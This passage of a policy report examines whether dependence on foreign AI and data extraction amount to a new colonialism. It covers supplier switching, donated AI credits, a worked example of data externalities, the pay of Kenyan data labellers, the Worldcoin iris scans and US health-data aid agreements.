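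These are good arguments against building a whole stack, but they apply less to limited projects. A government could reasonably run a small public computing centre so that its universities can train people, much as South Korea paid to learn industries in which it could not yet compete. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power for their work.

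### Whether dependence is a new colonialism

Much of Okolo and Raji's evidence is about unequal shares. The United States has almost half of the world's data centres, and China and the United States together hold 84 percent of AI patents. Such concentration does not by itself make a relationship colonial, since aircraft manufacturing is at least as concentrated and countries that buy aircraft are not called colonies of the manufacturers. But an AI supplier can cut off a customer faster than an aircraft manufacturer can. An airline can keep flying the planes it owns until the spare parts run out, while a ministry that uses a model over the internet loses it the same day.

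Critics have better evidence on who can test AI systems independently. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African projects that evaluated AI systems between 2022 and 2025, and found that African teams that designed a test but did not control the computing power, funding or model access had partial independence at most. Twelve projects is a small sample. In a 2025 joint exercise by national AI safety institutes, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running the models. Most of the other institutes were in rich countries and did not run the models, so the problem is partly how such exercises divide the work.

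A government can usually change its AI supplier, unlike colonial subjects, who could not change their ruler. Calling dependence on foreign AI "colonialism" also obscures the harm that refusing it would do to patients and farmers who now have no expert to ask. But the World Bank mostly measures sovereignty against full self-sufficiency, which few critics demand. These critics want a say over the terms of supply, which requires people who can test a model, read a contract and move to another supplier. If only one supplier were left, the critics would have the stronger case.

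### Ways to reduce dependence

The World Bank recommends a middle path between self-sufficiency and reliance on a single supplier. Open-weight models are the cheapest part of that path. Once a bank in Lagos has downloaded one, no foreign government can easily take it back. If the bank were then cut off, it would lose future improvements, which is far less disruptive than losing the service overnight. But serving millions of people still takes foreign chips or a foreign cloud. New releases are also less certain than they were. In July 2026 the research firm Trivium China described Beijing moving to limit the spread of its open models abroad, just as Washington moved to limit their entry into the United States.

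Using several suppliers also helps if they supply the same layer. A government with American chips, a Chinese cloud and a European model may still depend on each supplier, and it has to make the parts work together and obey three sets of rules. Two interchangeable clouds would protect it better, as the hospital example suggests, though they would cost more.

India and Brazil have shown how a public system can make it easy to switch suppliers. India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets any bank or app send money to any other. It handled more than 12 billion transactions in December 2023 and about 70 percent of the country's digital payments by volume that financial year. American companies still dominate the apps that customers use, with Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe carrying more than four-fifths of UPI payments. But customers can switch apps and still pay anyone, which limits what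 the companies can charge. Brazil's central bank launched a similar system, Pix, in 2020, and most Brazilian adults use it. In July 2025 the US government opened a trade investigation into Brazil, partly over complaints that it favoured payment services developed by its government. This suggests that trying to rely less on another country's companies can lead to trade disputes with that country.

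Payments need little computing power, so a public AI model would be much harder to provide than UPI. Governments could more easily copy UPI's open standard, by buying only AI services that let them export their data and records and switch to another model.

Buying together would give small countries more bargaining power. Latin American and Caribbean governments have bought vaccines through a joint fund since the late 1970s and usually pay less than they would alone. African governments could buy cloud services the same way. It would be harder to stop them from outbidding one another for investors, because they also compete with countries such as India, which has offered foreign cloud providers a tax holiday until 2047, and Uzbekistan, which offers data centres cheap electricity. Joint purchases of chips would also still need any export licences that the seller's government requires.

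### Donated AI

In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation committed $200 million over four years to health, education and farming programmes, including some in the United States. The foundation is providing grants and programme design, and Anthropic is providing technical staff and usage credits for its Claude models, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic has not said how much of the total is credits, which cost it less to provide than their list price. The money comes to about a cent a year for each of the 4.6 billion people who the partners say lack essential health services, so it could make particular ministries dependent but hardly whole economies.

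Some of the work should reduce dependence. Anthropic promises to publish datasets on local crops and tests of how well AI handles farming questions, and a government could use these to compare any company's model. Disease forecasts and screening for polio vaccines would be useful whoever supplied the software. Other parts could make it harder to switch to another supplier. Anthropic plans connectors that let Claude work inside health platforms, and if a ministry's staff build their routines around them, switching will cost more when the credits run out. Connectors that also work with other companies' models would avoid most of this problem.

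When Adan and colleagues judge who controls an evaluation, they count a philanthropic grant as the recipient's own resource for as long as it lasts. They count a company's credits as only partly the recipient's own, because the company can withdraw them. The US government can interfere too. Its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came a month after the partnership was announced, and Anthropic could not have kept those models running for a health ministry abroad.

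Donors could also pay for independent checks. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia over a decade. One unpublished audit, of a system that scored 3.9 million children for risk of harm, found that it mostly detected poverty. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want donors to make an independent audit a condition of funding, which they say no major funder does. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and would gain from the rule. Still, the rule would cost donors little, and a ministry would learn from the audit whether the free system was worth keeping before the credits expired.

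## Data and data work taken from poor countries

People who use a foreign AI service also supply it with data. A chatbot company can train its next model on users' questions, and a lender can learn from phone records who is likely to repay. Critics increasingly call this a new colonialism. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* lists five books published since 2022 with "empire" or "empires" in the title, and notes that the 2018 article that made the phrase "data colonialism" famous has more than 2,000 citations.

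### Four versions of the charge

Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York set out the thesis in Couldry and Mejias (2018), *Data colonialism*, and in their book *The Costs of Connection* (2019). From about 1500, European powers took land, minerals and labour, and the proceeds helped to finance industrial capitalism. Couldry and Mejias argue that companies now take human life in the form of data, and they expect this to feed a new stage of capitalism. In Couldry and Mejias (2019), *Making data colonialism liveable*, they say they mean colonialism literally, "not as a metaphor". They use the term "data relations" for arrangements such as accepting an app's terms to book a taxi, and they think these will become as ordinary as working for a wage.

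Couldry and Mejias's data colonialism thesis is not mainly about poor countries, because companies can extract data from anybody with a phone. They treat China and the West as two centres of the new order, and *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (Couldry and Mejias, 2025) applies the thesis to the American government. But they think the consequences are worse in places that historical colonialism left poor.

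The South African scholar Michael Kwet bases his argument on who owns the technology. In *Digital colonialism*, he defines digital colonialism as one country using digital technology to dominate another's politics, economy and social life. American companies own most of the software, cloud servers and networks that people in poor countries use, which gives them data, among other things. In South Africa, Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments, and it proposed collecting data on pupils from school into adulthood. Kwet's argument is the closest of these to dependency theory. Couldry and Mejias object that he says little about Chinese companies in Africa. He replies that China's technology companies mostly dominate at home, with exceptions such as Huawei and TikTok.

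In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), two of whom worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, look for old hierarchies in the way companies build and test AI, including in rich countries. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that used its voter-targeting tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's in 2017. They say it chose these countries partly for their weak data laws and meant to use the tools later in Britain and the United States. The Kenyan case fits that description less well, because by 2017 the company had already worked on the 2016 American presidential campaign. Mohamed and colleagues hope to change how researchers work, while Couldry and Mejias think reforming particular companies is not enough.

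Some African critics focus on who claims the authority to describe the continent. In 2016 Facebook announced that it would use satellite pictures and AI to map where people live across most of Africa. It presented the project as humanitarian, which to these critics sounded like the old claim to know what Africans need. They praise local AI work, such as a Kenyan team's program for spotting disease in cassava plants, but object to companies that import their own values and crowd out local products.

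### Violence, copying and free services

The communication scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord object that colonial rule involved brutal physical violence and data collection does not. In a talk summarised by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, Couldry granted that nobody threatens people with violence to make them accept terms of service. Couldry and Mejias (2021) reply in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* that colonial powers also used law and science to take what they wanted, and that the core of colonialism was a few people's claim to the world's resources.

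This reply makes violence sound like one method among several. In the Congo Free State, a man who refused to collect rubber risked his life, whereas a Kenyan who deletes an app loses only the use of it. Data collection alone is therefore not subjugation, although a government can use the data to subjugate people. *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"*, a critique from a Dutch university, makes the related argument that Couldry and Mejias give colonialism a fixed essence and neglect its history.

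Data also differ from land because copying them does not stop people from using them, whereas a farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it. Facebook's map displaced no villages, and the company later gave the maps to aid organisations. Couldry and Mejias do not answer this objection directly, but they reject the slogan that data are the new oil, arguing that data do not exist until somebody arranges people's lives so that a machine can record them. On this view, people lose some of their freedom and privacy instead of a possession. That is a good argument for privacy law, but it weakens the comparison with seized land.

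Some knowledge loses its value when outsiders copy it. THISDAYLIVE's *Africa Risks New Colonialism Through AI, Data Extraction, Gabi-Williams Warns* (November 2026) reports on a speech by the Nigerian curator Olatoun Gabi-Williams. As museums return African artefacts, she expects foreign technology companies to interview the experts who know what the objects mean and keep the recordings in their own databases. Some of this knowledge is sacred or belongs to a whole community, so publishing it would do harm even if nobody made money from it. She wants African institutions to hold the databases and decide who sees what.

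Users also get free services, such as search, maps and messaging, in return for their data. Couldry and Mejias compare the companies' promises of connection and progress with the civilising mission that colonial powers claimed. The promises are similar, but that does not show that users get a bad deal. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 from each user in the United States and Canada and around $5 from each user in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, because advertisers pay little to reach people who have little to spend. If Facebook had handed over all of its revenue at that rate, an African user would have received perhaps $20 a year. Free messaging is probably worth more than that to many people. Still, users have no say in the price of their data, and economists have an explanation for why it is close to zero.

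### Why one person's data are worth so little

Companies use data about some people to predict what similar people will do. A lender that has studied a thousand market traders can guess a good deal about the next one before she fills in a form. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this lowers the price of everybody's data. Economists call the effect a data externality, because one person's sale of data affects people who had no part in it.

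Suppose a company would earn $10 from each of two traders, Achieng and Wanjiru, if it knew everything about her, including the highest price she would pay for a loan. Achieng would need $5 to make up for her lost privacy, and Wanjiru $20. If the two had nothing in common, the company would buy Achieng's data for $5 but not Wanjiru's.

Now suppose their habits have a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that one woman's habits predict the other's perfectly. The share of the company's uncertainty about one woman that the other's data remove is the square of the correlation:

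0.95² ≈ 0.90

Once Achieng has sold her data, the company knows 90 percent of what it wanted to know about Wanjiru. Wanjiru's own data add only the last 10 percent, which is worth $1 to the company. She has already lost most of her privacy, so she will sell the rest for 10 percent of $20, or $2. Achieng reasons the same way and accepts 50 cents if she expects Wanjiru to sell.

| The company buys from | It earns | It pays | Its profit |
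|---|---|---|---|
| Achieng only | $19 | $5 | $14 |
| Wanjiru only | $19 | $20 | −$1 |
| Both | $20 | $2.50 | $17.50 |

The company buys data from both women. It pays them $2.50 for privacy that they valued at $25, so they lose $22.50 and the company gains $17.50. Both women would have been better off if neither had sold, but neither can ensure that alone. This result depends on each woman expecting the other to sell, which is reasonable once millions of people already have.

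Wanjiru already owns her data in this example and still gets only $2, so giving her legal ownership would not help her. The World Bank reaches the same conclusion about AI in general. Even if many people withheld their data, companies with the largest existing collections would keep their advantage. Acemoglu and colleagues find that platforms still pay too little when they compete, and that competition can even make users worse off.

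The two women would do better bargaining together. They would refuse anything under $25 and the company would offer no more than $20, so both women would keep their privacy. If Wanjiru valued her privacy at only $8, a sale would make sense, because the company's $20 would exceed their combined loss of $13. Together they could insist on at least $13, compared with the $1.30 in total they would get by selling separately.

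Data cooperatives try to bargain in this way for larger groups. Pilot projects in India and Kenya are testing them with gig workers and others in informal jobs, but there is little evidence yet on whether they work at scale. India has also set up consent managers, services through which people decide who may see their records. These make it easier to switch banks or lenders, but by the World Bank's reasoning they should do little to raise the price people get for their data, because each person still decides alone. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that would alter each person's data before passing it on, so that it no longer revealed anything about other people.

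Poor people often lose out because companies know too little about them, not too much, as in the example. In 2016 an entrepreneur in Bengaluru described women who borrow 1,000 rupees each morning to buy fish and repay 1,200 that evening. He wanted to build an app that would lend them the same amount for a repayment of 1,050 and, after eight months, give each woman a record that she could take to a bank. The app's charge of 5 percent a day is still far more than a bank would ask, but it is a quarter of the moneylender's. The app could also sell its list of trustworthy borrowers to anybody. For these women, the risk of exclusion that Lechuga López and Lara describe may be worse than the loss of privacy.

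### Feedback loops

Low prices for data help the companies that already have the most users. When people use an AI service, they produce data that the company uses to improve it, and the better service attracts more people. A new company with few users has little data for improving its own service.

The loop is probably strongest in services that need records of particular people or places, such as lending, maps and speech recognition in local languages. It has been weaker than this account suggests for general chatbots, because their makers train them largely on text from the public internet. DeepSeek also caught up with much larger rivals partly by copying their methods. A company in Lagos can therefore start from an open-weight model, but it has no access to a rival's lending records.

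Companies also face fewer legal limits in poor countries. By 2026, 73 percent of developing countries had passed data protection laws, compared with 98 percent of advanced economies, and the World Bank team says developing countries rarely enforce theirs.

### Workers who label data

Companies get some of their data by paying workers to mark the pedestrians in a street photograph, rate a chatbot's answers, or read violent text so that a model can learn to recognise it. Mohamed and colleagues point out that the work brings income and flexible hours to places with few jobs, and that many of these places are former colonies with weak labour protection.

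The best-documented case is in Nairobi. In January 2023 *TIME* magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture, which OpenAI used to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour. Kenya's minimum wage was about $1.20 an hour, according to the World Bank, and *TIME* put the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi at $1.52. Even the lowest rate was probably better than the pay in many of the informal jobs that make up 85 percent of employment in sub-Saharan Africa, but the labellers spent nine hours a day reading about subjects such as child abuse.

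OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, at least six times what the workers took home. Sama said that the rate also covered its buildings, managers and staff benefits. The three contracts were worth about $200,000, enough for about 16,000 hours of work at that rate. Paying each worker another $2 an hour would have added about $32,000. When the report appeared, investors were discussing a valuation of about $29 billion for OpenAI.

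That gap does not measure the value of the workers' contribution, because ChatGPT also needed engineers, chips and a great deal of text. Employers usually pay what it takes to fill a job, and many Kenyans with good English needed one. The World Bank says a few companies do much of the hiring, including Scale AI, Sama, CloudFactory and Appen, so workers have few other options. Economists call this monopsony, and it lets employers pay workers less than they add to the value of the product. If employers had to compete harder for informed workers, they would probably have to pay a premium for such distressing work and provide proper psychological care.

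Conditions elsewhere look similar. Kwet writes that content moderators in India, who remove violent and sexual posts from social media, earn as little as $3,500 a year, up from $1,400. Fairwork, a research project that rates online labour platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, found that none of the 16 platforms it reviewed met its basic standards. Workers on these platforms complain of late pay, sudden shutdowns, and contracts that send any dispute to a court in another country.

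Kenyan courts have begun to test those arrangements. In 2023 Facebook moderators in Nairobi sued Meta, Facebook's owner, and Sama, their direct employer. Doctors diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety among the moderators. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because none of its own staff did this work there. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. The ruling did not decide whether Meta had treated them badly, but it means an American company cannot avoid Kenyan courts simply by hiring through a contractor. A Kenyan bill introduced in 2024 would have made the local outsourcing company answerable for such claims instead of its foreign client. Its supporters wanted to attract more of this work.

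### When AI does the labelling

Some of the work is already disappearing. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi and two colleagues at the University of Zurich compared ChatGPT with crowd workers at sorting tweets and news articles by topic and viewpoint. ChatGPT was more accurate and cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of what the crowd workers cost. By 2026 labeling data with AI was routine. The World Bank's team used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google to label data for its report on AI.

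Demand for data work has moved towards experts. Mercor, an American company that recruits people to train AI models, said in 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $85 an hour on average. That is more than 40 times the top rate on the Nairobi contract. Mercor looks for lawyers, doctors, bankers and programmers who can write difficult problems and judge the answers, and most of Sama's former workers lack those qualifications. Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, had already shut out workers in Kenya in March 2024, with almost no notice.

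Nobody has a reliable count of the labelling jobs Kenya has lost, and people there still do work that models handle badly. But the change shows how an industry can exploit workers and then exclude them within a few years. Campaigns for better pay have less force when clients can instead use a model that costs a fraction of a cent per label.

### Iris scans in Kenya

In July 2023 thousands of Kenyans queued in Nairobi to have a metal sphere photograph their eyes for a project called Worldcoin. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, ran the project. Worldcoin turned each iris pattern into a code that could prove online that an account belonged to a real person and not an AI program. New members received cryptocurrency worth about $50, more than 40 hours' pay at the minimum wage.

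Iris scans are an exception to the rule that one person's data make another's worthless. No two people's irises are the same, so the company could not guess one person's from another's and had to pay each of them. The payments raised the main legal question, which was whether people who needed $50 had consented freely.

Kenya's government suspended the scans on 2 August 2023, about nine days after the launch, when roughly 350,000 people had signed up. Police later dropped a criminal investigation. In May 2025 the High Court ruled that the company had broken Kenya's 2019 data protection law by failing to assess the risks properly beforehand and by using cryptocurrency to induce people to consent. The judge ordered the company to delete the data within seven days under the supervision of the country's data regulator.

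Tools for Humanity did not offer the tokens to Americans until May 2025, because of uncertainty about American cryptocurrency rules. This supports the claim of Mohamed and colleagues that companies try things first where regulation is weaker. But richer countries objected too. In March 2024 Spain ordered the company to stop collecting iris data, and in January 2025 Brazil's regulator banned payment for iris scans. Kenya's courts took almost two years to enforce the law, but they did not drive out AI companies in general.

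### Health records and American aid

A government can bargain over data on behalf of its whole population, as a cooperative does for its members. The United States began negotiating with African governments over health records in late 2025, after it closed its main aid agency. Its new health strategy replaced many programmes run by charities with agreements between governments. These offered several years of money for HIV, malaria and other diseases, asked the recipients to spend more themselves, and required them to share health data and, often, samples of dangerous germs. The stated purposes were to detect outbreaks and check how governments spent the money.

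Kenya signed first, on 4 December 2025. The United States promised up to $1.6 billion over five years, about $6 a year for each Kenyan, and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million. A week later the High Court suspended only the parts of the agreement that would transfer personal medical data, after a consumer group argued that they violated Kenyans' privacy. The government answered that Kenyan law would still apply and that the United States would see only combined figures without names.

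More than a dozen other African governments had signed similar agreements by early 2026. In February 2026 Zimbabwe withdrew from talks over $367 million in funding, saying it would have to share samples and data for years without any guarantee of access to the vaccines or treatments that came from them. Zambia also objected to part of its draft, and health campaigners accused Washington of tying Zambia's funding to access to its minerals.

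The United States pays for much of the HIV treatment in several of these countries, so a government that refuses puts patients at risk. Zimbabwe gave up $4 to $5 per person a year. Collective bargaining therefore works less well than the example of the two traders suggests when a ministry needs the other side's money.

Refusing to share any data would also have drawbacks. Medical AI trained on data from patients in rich countries has already given poor advice in Nigeria, and developers cannot correct such errors without African records. Weekly district totals are usually enough to track an outbreak, but training a diagnostic model requires individual records. A ministry could share the totals and separately license the records to companies in return for cheap access to the products made from them.
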